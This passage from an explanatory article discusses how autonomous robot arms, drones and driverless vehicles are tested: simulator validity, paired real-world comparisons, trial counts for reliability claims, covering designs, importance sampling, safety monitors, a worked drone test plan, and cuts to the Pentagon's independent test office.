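Putting C and D in the wrong order barely lowers the correlation because A and B are so much worse. Researchers therefore often report a second measure, the mean maximum rank violation. *SimFoundry* (2026) explains how to calculate it. For each robot, researchers take the largest difference in real score between it and any robot that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it. They then average these differences over all the robots. For Simulator 1 the result is (0 + 0 + 2 + 2) / 4 = 1 percentage point, which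 is small because C and D are almost equally good. For Simulator 2 it is zero. Simulator 2 halves the rates, but this affects neither measure.

A simulator can rank robot controllers correctly and still mispredict how often they succeed. *DREAM* (2026) tested three kinds of neural network that control robot arms, both on a real arm and in a simulated reconstruction of its workspace. Simulated and real success rates had correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 on two tasks, and the networks ranked in the same order in both settings, but the simulated rates were too low. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a lower correlation, 0.91, but its simulated rates clustered around the real ones. Its simulator may therefore be better for predicting success rates, despite the lower correlation.

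Rankings often carry over better than rates because an error that affects every system equally cancels out in a comparison. If a simulated gripper is slightly too slippery, all the arms drop more objects, but their order may stay the same. Rankings fail to carry over when the error favours some systems over others, as sliding along walls probably did. Small differences between systems can also easily disappear in deployment. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) claims only that a model that does substantially better in its simulator is likely to do better on a real robot. That claim is based on tests with starting positions like those used to train the simulator.

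### Robot arms at seven universities

Real tests can also give conflicting results, since a laboratory usually tries a robot on a few tasks in a few scenes. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) spread the testing across seven universities that own the same type of robot arm. It compared seven neural networks that move the arm autonomously, using camera images and a written instruction.

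Each evaluator chose a scene and a task and received two of the networks without knowing which they were. The evaluator ran one after the other from nearly the same starting position, scored how far each got in the task, and said which did better. Software then ranked the networks from 612 such comparisons, allowing for differences in how hard the tasks were and in which tasks suited each network.

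This design combines Brunswik's approach with the systematic one. Scenes and tasks vary widely, but each pair of networks faces the same scene, so a difference between them is unlikely to come from the lighting or the furniture. However, the evaluators chose their tasks freely rather than drawing them at random from the places where people will use robots. Atreya and colleagues also note that the method makes it hard to vary one condition at a time, so it can show which network is better but not why.

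To check the ranking, evaluators also ran the other five networks on every task, for 4,284 attempts in all. The ranking from paired comparisons agreed with these full results better than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did, and it was already good after about 100 comparisons. But the full results came from the same scenes and tasks as the pairs, which gave the paired method an advantage. A fairer check would use new scenes at an eighth university.

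The ranking also doesn't show how often a network succeeds. Evaluators regularly gave two attempts the same score but still preferred one, for example because the arm's movement looked more confident. A network could therefore win most of its comparisons by failing in ways that evaluators preferred.

Other teams have since used RoboArena's real results to check simulators. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compared its simulated results with 752 real attempts at picking up objects and found a correlation of 0.96 between the scores and 0.98 between the rankings. It had fewer real attempts at opening and closing things, and the agreement there was less certain. *RoboWorld* (2026) replaced the real scene with a neural network that predicts what the robot's camera would show after each movement. Its ranking of eight arm-controlling networks closely matched the real one, and agreement improved as the trials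 covered more scenes and tasks. Both results support using simulation to choose between systems, but they are weaker evidence about places unlike the university rooms where the real tests took place.

### How fragile a success rate can be

Even a very high success rate may depend on details that nobody would think to report. In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026) tested networks that control robot arms on a common simulated benchmark. In six of its ten tasks, the object the arm must pick up is in the same place in all 50 standard starting set-ups. The researchers moved it by 4 to 12 centimetres and kept only the positions where a separate network still succeeded at least 75 per cent of the time, showing that the task remained possible.

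| Network | Standard positions | Moved positions |
|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA-LP | 98.5% | 61.0% |
| π0.5 | 98.2% | 89.5% |
| X-VLA | 97.8% | 22.1% |
| SmolVLA | 94.3% | 36.9% |
| π0 | 87.3% | 12.9% |

The top three models are within a percentage point of one another on the standard positions but up to 67 points apart on the moved positions, where π0.5 ranks first. The standard test therefore did not predict the rates or the full ranking after a change of a few centimetres.

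Settings unrelated to the scene also mattered. Each network plans several movements at a time, and the user decides how many the arm makes before it looks again. When π0.5 looked again after ten movements instead of fifty, its success on the moved positions rose from 40.2 to 89.5 per cent. Extra training can also do damage that the standard score doesn't show. On one task, it cut π0.5's success on the moved positions from 93.3 to 34.7 per cent, while the standard score stayed at 100 per cent.

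### The missing outdoor comparisons

All these paired studies took place indoors or in simulation. The closest comparison for outdoor machines is Carruth and colleagues' check of their simulations against real runs on gravel, but it compared a simulator with a field trial, not a field trial with deployment.

Armies are well placed to fill this gap because they try many drones on ranges and then use some of them. They would need each model's success rate on the range and in service, for the same kind of task. They would also have to account for buying mainly the models that did well. If an army had bought only robots C and D from the invented example, it would have service records only for two machines of nearly equal quality that the test had ranked in the wrong order. The test would look worthless, although it had correctly screened out A and B. To avoid this, the army could put a few lower-scoring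 drones into low-risk use and record how they do.

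## How to design a test programme

Nobody can fly a drone in every condition it will meet, so a test team has to decide how many trials to run, in which conditions and in what order. The number of trials limits what the team can claim.

### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a drone completes n independent flights without a failure. If its true failure rate is f, the chance of this clean record is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

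upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Flights without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

So 59 straight successes support a claim of 95 per cent reliability, and 299 support 99 per cent.

A team that allows no failures will reject many good drones. A drone with a true success rate of 99 per cent has a 45 per cent chance of failing at least once in 59 flights. If the team instead allows one failure in 93 flights, it can still claim 95 per cent reliability, and the good drone's chance of passing rises from 55 to 76 per cent. The team has to choose the rule before it starts, because a team that keeps flying until the results look good will pass worse drones than the rule is meant to allow.

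The formula also assumes that flights are independent, but flights in one place on one day share the weather, the ground, the crew and often the battery. In the extreme case, a drone always works on cool days and always fails on hot ones. Then 59 successful flights on one cool day count as a single trial, and up to 95 per cent of days could be hot. Ten successful flights on each of six days count as six trials, which lowers that upper bound to 39 per cent.

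Most cases are less extreme. A common approximation is:

effective number of flights = flights / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If a team makes ten flights a day and the correlation between two results from the same day is 0.2 (0 means they are unrelated, 1 means they always match), 60 flights are worth about 21 independent ones. Spreading the flights over 60 days would nearly triple the evidence, but travel would cost more.

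### Rare failures

The best-known version of this problem concerns driverless cars. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, worked out how far such cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. At the time, US traffic caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. With no deaths during the test, the distance for 95 per cent confidence is:

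−ln(0.05) / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

The test would require about 440 million kilometres of driving. A hundred cars driving day and night at 40 kilometres an hour would need over 12 years, and any death would lengthen the test. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale.

Paddock said in a company statement quoted by Fortune (2016) that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, and that even 10 million would not support statistical conclusions about safety. By the formula, 10 million miles without a death are compatible with a death rate 27 times the human one. Fleets have since driven much further. Waymo's taxis passed 100 million miles without a human driver in 2025, but the company was already selling rides to the public by then.

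Common failures take far less testing to measure than rare ones. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* cites Smith's earlier estimate of how far a car must drive without a crash to show, with 99 per cent confidence, that it crashes less often than a human driver. The distance is 725,000 miles if all crashes count, but 300 million miles if only fatal ones do. Similarly, a drone team can measure how often missions fail, but it can't fly enough to measure how often its drone will kill someone.

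Evidence from outside the test can shorten it. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) calculates that 69 million miles would be enough if people already had 90 per cent confidence that the cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers. Confidence of 90 per cent means odds of 9 to 1, and 95 per cent means 19 to 1, so the driving only has to slightly more than double the odds. The 275 million miles would multiply the odds by 20.

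The test can therefore be shorter only because of the earlier confidence, which needs its own justification. The paper suggests backing up the neural networks with simpler safety systems that engineers can verify. If the confidence is misplaced, the shorter test is poor at revealing it, because cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 47 per cent chance of covering 69 million miles without a death, compared with 5 per cent for 275 million miles.

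### Choosing the conditions

Repeating a test 299 times under one condition shows almost nothing about how the system will perform under others. The Department of Defense's guidebook on testing autonomous systems lists weather, terrain, clutter, opponents and teammates as factors, and estimates that they could easily combine in billions or trillions of ways.

Even five factors at three levels each make 243 combinations. Many faults need only one or two conditions to appear, however, and a covering design exploits this. It is a list of runs in which every pair of levels occurs together at least once. There are 90 such pairs here, and each run covers ten of them, so 12 runs are enough:

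| Run | Air | Wind | Light | Ground | Radio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cool | Calm | Bright | Grass | Quiet |
| 2 | Cool | Breeze | Overcast | Sand | Quiet |
| 3 | Cool | Strong | Dusk | Gravel | Jammed |
| 4 | Warm | Calm | Overcast | Gravel | Quiet |
| 5 | Warm | Breeze | Dusk | Grass | Crowded |
| 6 | Warm | Strong | Bright | Sand | Crowded |
| 7 | Hot | Calm | Dusk | Sand | Jammed |
| 8 | Hot | Breeze | Bright | Gravel | Crowded |
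| 9 | Hot | Strong | Overcast | Grass | Jammed |
| 10 | Hot | Strong | Dusk | Sand | Quiet |
| 11 | Cool | Calm | Overcast | Gravel | Crowded |
| 12 | Warm | Breeze | Bright | Grass | Jammed |

Suppose a drone fails whenever hot air and strong wind coincide. It will fail in runs 9 and 10 and pass the rest. Those two runs have nothing else in common, and the drone passes other runs with heat or strong wind alone, which suggests that the combination causes the failure. Testing one factor at a time would have missed the fault.

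The design covers at most 120 of the 270 possible combinations of three levels. One that it leaves out is hot air, strong wind and bright sun, which often occur together in a desert. The design can also miss an intermittent fault. If the drone fails in a third of flights in heat and strong wind, it has a 44 per cent chance of passing both runs in those conditions.

A covering design doesn't estimate a failure rate either. The drone in the example fails 2 of its 12 runs, or 17 per cent, but if heat and strong wind coincide in only 1 per cent of real flights, it will fail in only 1 per cent of real flights. Testers could correct for the difference with the transport formula, but that requires a success rate for each combination of conditions that occurs in use, which 12 runs don't provide.

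### Searching for failures

With a covering design, testers choose all the runs beforehand. In an adaptive search, a program uses each result to choose the next test. For example, to find the wind speed between 0 and 16 metres per second at which a simulated drone crashes, the program could try 8, then 4 or 12 depending on the result, and keep halving the range. This locates the limit to within half a metre per second in five flights, whereas testing evenly spaced speeds would take about 30.

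When there are many factors, the test programme fits a rough model to the results so far and runs the next tests under conditions where the system seems to go from success to failure. The Department of Defense recommends this method for choosing which conditions to test in real flights, because it works even when nobody fully understands the software being tested.

An unconstrained search for failures may return useless ones, such as a crash in a hurricane. Adaptive stress testing, which *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applies to road vehicles, instead looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure. The search program gains points for causing a failure and loses points for each improbable event it uses.

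A search still doesn't reveal how often failures happen, because it picks hard conditions on purpose. Importance sampling does, by running rare conditions more often and then giving each result less weight:

failure rate = average over all test flights of (1 if failed, 0 if not) × (natural chance of the conditions / chance used in the test)

Suppose severe gusts occur in 1 per cent of flights, and a drone fails in a fifth of those and never otherwise. Its overall failure rate is 0.2 per cent, so 1,000 ordinary simulated flights would contain about two failures. If testers put severe gusts into half of the 1,000 flights, they should see about 100 failures, each with a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02. The estimated failure rate is then 100 × 0.02 / 1,000, or 0.2 per cent. Testers would need about 55,000 ordinary flights to estimate it with the same precision.

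In 2023 Feng, Sun and colleagues reported in Nature that they had used this idea to test a real driverless car. The car drove on a test track while a computer fed it simulated traffic, whose drivers had learned when a dangerous manoeuvre would be most informative. The method made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. A year later, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues trained a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to produce sequences of events that end in failure. This approach helps when failures take many different forms.

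At the upper figure, a test of 275 million miles would shrink to 2,750 miles. But it would cover only crashes caused by the kinds of traffic in the model, not those caused by a wet sensor or a worn brake. The weights can also be wrong. If severe gusts really occur in 3 per cent of flights, the drone in the example fails three times as often as estimated, and simulating more flights would make the estimate look more precise without correcting it.

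### From indoors to the field and back

Simulations can cover millions of situations because they simplify them, while realistic trials are too slow and expensive to cover many. The Department of Defense therefore recommends alternating between the two. A team starts with single components, such as a camera and its detector, and runs large batches of simulated tests. It then reserves realistic trials for conditions where the outcome is in doubt, since a flight that is sure to succeed or fail reveals little. If a trial's result differs from the simulation's, the simulation is usually flawed, so the team corrects it and runs the batch again.

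The Army's test centre at Aberdeen in Maryland often received autonomous vehicles only weeks before soldiers were due to see them demonstrated, too late for a full set of tests. Bergin and other Army engineers describe a $16 million project to test such vehicles' software in simulation first. Looking back at an earlier system, they estimated that 2.5 hours of simulation would have revealed what took 8 to 10 weeks on the track, at a fiftieth of the cost. They helped build the tool, and the comparison is hypothetical, since nobody ran the simulation before the track tests. They also write that live testing is still necessary.

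The same project shows how testers can mix real and simulated parts. In December 2021, engineers put a real Army truck on a vehicle treadmill and had it follow a simulated lead truck that a person drove around a digital copy of a test track. When they placed a simulated deer in the road, the real truck stopped. Because they had switched off the truck's own sensors and fed it simulated data, the test covered its decisions and some of its mechanics, but not whether its scanner could detect a deer.

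Drone testers have also combined real and simulated vehicles. In an interview in Barton (2025), *Testing Without Being a Tester*, Bill D'Amico, who helped develop the Watchdog safety monitor at Johns Hopkins University, describes two real drones at Edwards Air Force Base that searched together for a simulated ground vehicle. Engineers could repeat the test with the vehicle on exactly the same path, while the drones flew in real wind.

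These methods suggest starting with indoor screening, which removes simple, obvious faults before they waste a day on a range. The first outdoor flights should follow soon, while the design is still easy to change, because they show which conditions the indoor tests left out. When something fails outdoors, the team recreates the failure indoors to find the cause, fixes it, and checks that the failure has gone. It then tests outdoors again, since the fix may not work there or may have caused a new fault.

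A team can recreate a failure only if it knows what the machine sensed and decided. The guidebook calls for "cognitive instrumentation", which records the machine's position, its software's model of the surroundings and the reasons for its actions. Engineers can then tell whether a bad sensor or a bad decision caused a failure. The guidebook says that few tools for this exist yet.

Testing continues after the machine enters service. The guidebook suggests certifying machines for one task at a time, as instructors do with trainees. A drone might start with daytime inspections in light wind and later qualify for inspections at dusk.

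### Safeguards and assurance cases

An onboard safety monitor like the Watchdog can reduce how much testing the rest of the software needs. The Department of Defense states that the evidence requirements for certification are less strict when a system has a validated monitor.

Suppose a drone makes a dangerous mistake in at most 1 flight in 100, and its monitor misses at most 1 mistake in 20. If the two kinds of failure are independent, harm occurs in at most 1 flight in 2,000. A team can support the first figure with 299 flights free of dangerous mistakes, and the second by deliberately causing 59 mistakes and having the monitor catch them all. These 358 trials give at least 90 per cent confidence in the limit of 1 in 2,000. Testing that limit directly, with the same confidence, would take about 4,600 flights without harm.

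This calculation doesn't hold if one cause can make both the drone and its monitor fail, for example if someone jams a satellite receiver they both rely on. The 59 violations also have to resemble the mistakes the drone will make in use. The guidebook acknowledges that the safe limits are hard to define and that the monitor also needs testing.

An assurance case brings all this evidence together in a written argument. The team states a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims that evidence can support, and lists what could defeat each one. For the drone above, one branch might run:

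- **Claim:** the drone harms nobody in at least 1,999 flights out of 2,000.
- **Smaller claims:** dangerous mistakes are rare, the monitor catches most of them, and the two do not fail together.
- **Evidence:** 299 flights, 59 planned violations, and a wiring diagram that shows separate position sensors.
- **Possible defeaters:** the flights all took place in summer, or a software update has changed the monitor.

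Writing the argument down lets a critic challenge a particular step. It doesn't strengthen the evidence, and a long, tidy document can make a weak case look authoritative. According to the guidebook, it is hard to work out how much confidence the whole argument deserves when some steps rest on judgement.

### One small drone and 120 flights

Suppose a company has a small drone that inspects road bridges by itself in daylight and at dusk. The company can afford 120 real flights and wants to show with 95 per cent confidence that the drone completes at least 90 per cent of its inspections. To show this, it needs 29 flights with no failures, 46 with at most one, or 61 with at most two.

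| Stage | Place | Real flights |
|---|---|---|
| Search for failures | Simulator | 0 |
| Covering design, run twice, and a retest | Hall | 28 |
| First outdoor days | Three bridges | 12 |
| Recreating a field failure and testing the fix | Heated hall with lamps | 14 |
| Return to the field | Bridges on hot afternoons | 5 |
| Final trial | Two bridges | 61 |

The simulator costs little, so the company runs 100,000 flights and finds that most failures involve strong wind. It then flies each of the covering design's 12 runs twice in a hall, feeding recorded interference to the satellite receiver by cable. The drone fails all four flights that combine strong wind with dim light, because dim light requires longer exposures and the wind shakes the camera. The company shortens the exposures and repeats the four flights successfully.

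Next the company tests the drone outdoors for three days, with four flights at a different bridge each day. If a quarter of days are hot and sunny, three days chosen at random would have a 42 per cent chance of including no such day, so the company waits for a hot day. That afternoon the drone lands early on all four flights. Its log shows that the processor reached its temperature limit, although it had worked in hot air in the hall.

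The company suspects direct sunlight. Back in the hall, it flies the drone ten times in hot air, five with solar lamps on and five with them off, in random order. The drone overheats in all five flights with the lamps on and in none with them off. If the lamps made no difference, this result would occur by chance in one of 252 possible orderings. The company fits a larger heat sink and makes four more flights with the lamps on, all successful, followed by five on hot afternoons at the bridges.

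The company now freezes the design and software for the final trial. The 59 earlier flights can't count towards the claim, because the drone has changed and the company chose many of the conditions because they were difficult. To keep the flights fairly independent, it flies the drone once a day at each of two distant bridges, at random times, for a month. The drone passes if it fails at most twice. If its true success rate is 97 per cent, it has a 72 per cent chance of passing. Under the 29-flight rule the chance would be 41 per cent, which is why the company saved half its budget for this stage.

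A pass would support the claim for those two bridges in that month's weather, but not for ice or for a bridge with more radio clutter. If the drone failed three times, the company could not honestly dismiss one of the failures as bad luck, and would have to find more money, make a weaker claim or stop.

After the launch, the company keeps counting failures. If customers make 100 flights a month and the failure rate is still 3 per cent, the chance of eight or more failures in a month is only about 1 per cent, so eight is a sensible number at which to investigate.

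### Time in the field or in the simulator

Trent Emeneker, who helped run the Alaska jamming trial, wants far more field testing. He told C4ISRNET that engineers have to work alongside soldiers and be out testing, and that "we have to do it all the time". The trial partly supports him. Most of the companies had never flown their systems outside a laboratory, and they had trouble following routes and keeping track of targets. Some of those faults would probably have appeared on a first day outdoors, even without jamming.

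Constant field testing exposes problems but is a slow way to find their causes, and after each change to the drone, the team has to start building the test record for a reliability claim again. It also suits cheap drones better than driverless trucks, because a team can afford to lose some of the drones. Some self-driving car developers drive first and fix problems afterwards, which D'Amico thinks is not good enough for military AI.

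The guidebook relies much more on simulation, but it describes simulation as a complement to live tests and warns that people may trust the simulated results too much. Its weakness is a shortage of evidence. It says its staged process will probably save more than it costs, but reports no programme that measured both the savings and the costs. It does not claim that its methods guarantee success.

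The guidebook is advisory, and the Pentagon's binding policies only partly agree with it. In December 2025 GAO compared those policies with good practice in product development, such as involving testers early, testing in repeated cycles and collecting users' views throughout. The policies for software and urgent purchases reflected some of these practices, but those for the two purchasing routes that account for most weapons spending largely did not.

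The guidebook and Emeneker disagree less than they seem to, since the guidebook ends in realistic field exercises and Emeneker's companies would have saved range time by screening their drones first. How a team should split its budget depends mainly on what a field day costs and how often its simulator has correctly predicted field results, both of which the team can measure. In the bridge example, a simulator that modelled sunlight would have saved the company a trip, but the company had no reason to model sunlight until a drone overheated.

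### Who should judge the result

A test programme also needs someone to decide whether the machine has passed, however much indoor or field testing it includes. Developers know their system best, but they lose money if it fails. They choose the conditions, classify the failures and decide what to publish, and each of these choices can raise a success rate without anyone lying.

The US Congress voted to create the Pentagon's operational test office in 1983 to keep that judgement separate. A letter from two Democrats in Congress to the defence secretary, published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), lists the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam and the Sergeant York gun among the reasons. The gun's decisive operational tests took place two years after the vote, so only its earlier problems can have influenced it.

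On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), limited it to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support, at least at first. Hegseth justified the cuts by saying that they would save more than $300 million a year and that an internal review had found redundant work that was not required by law and slowed the delivery of weapons.

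A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. The remaining staff had more programmes than before, some in fields they did not know well, and lost access to test data for about two months. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office had 126 civilian posts before the cuts, 106 of them filled.

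The number of programmes the office oversees also fell, from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025. Some of that fall came from programmes merging or ending, not from the staff cuts. Figures in GAO's appendix add up to 45 civilian posts by January 2026, so the office has regained a few of those it lost. If it still oversees 173 programmes, it now has about four for each civilian post, compared with two before.

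Oversight is particularly limited for fast-track programmes, which skip some of the usual steps. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 such programmes in February 2026. The office's staff told GAO they feared that the armed forces might use this route to avoid operational tests.

None of this proves that the cuts have let a bad weapon through. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* notes that GAO found a risk, not a confirmed case. Much of the evidence comes from the office's own staff, who know the workload but have an interest in getting colleagues back. But Warren complains in her letter that by May 2026 the Pentagon had provided no analysis to justify the reorganisation. The Sergeant York cost $1.8 billion, or six years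 of the promised savings. The cuts would therefore lose money if, in that time, they let through one comparable failure that a full-strength office would have stopped.

Outsiders can also no longer use the office's public annual reports as a check. According to the letter, the reports had disappeared from the office's website by 31 July 2026, and *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) confirms that the office took all of them down. The public had learned from those reports that the F-35 fleet was less reliable than the armed forces expected.

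Hegseth's complaint about delay has some merit. Evaluators who arrive at the end can repeat tests that developers have already run, and find faults when they are most expensive to fix. Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing* mentions proposals to combine developmental and operational testing, which would reduce the number of test flights. D'Amico also wants the results of each to inform the other. Evaluators can join early and use the developer's data without giving up their independence, provided they choose the final test conditions and the developer cannot overrule their verdict.

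An office that oversees large weapon programmes will never examine every small drone, but a small company can arrange independent testing cheaply. The bridge inspectors could run the first 59 flights themselves, then pay an outside laboratory to fly the last 61. The laboratory would choose the flight times at random, apply a written definition of failure and publish the number of failures, whatever it was. Its fee would not depend on the result.
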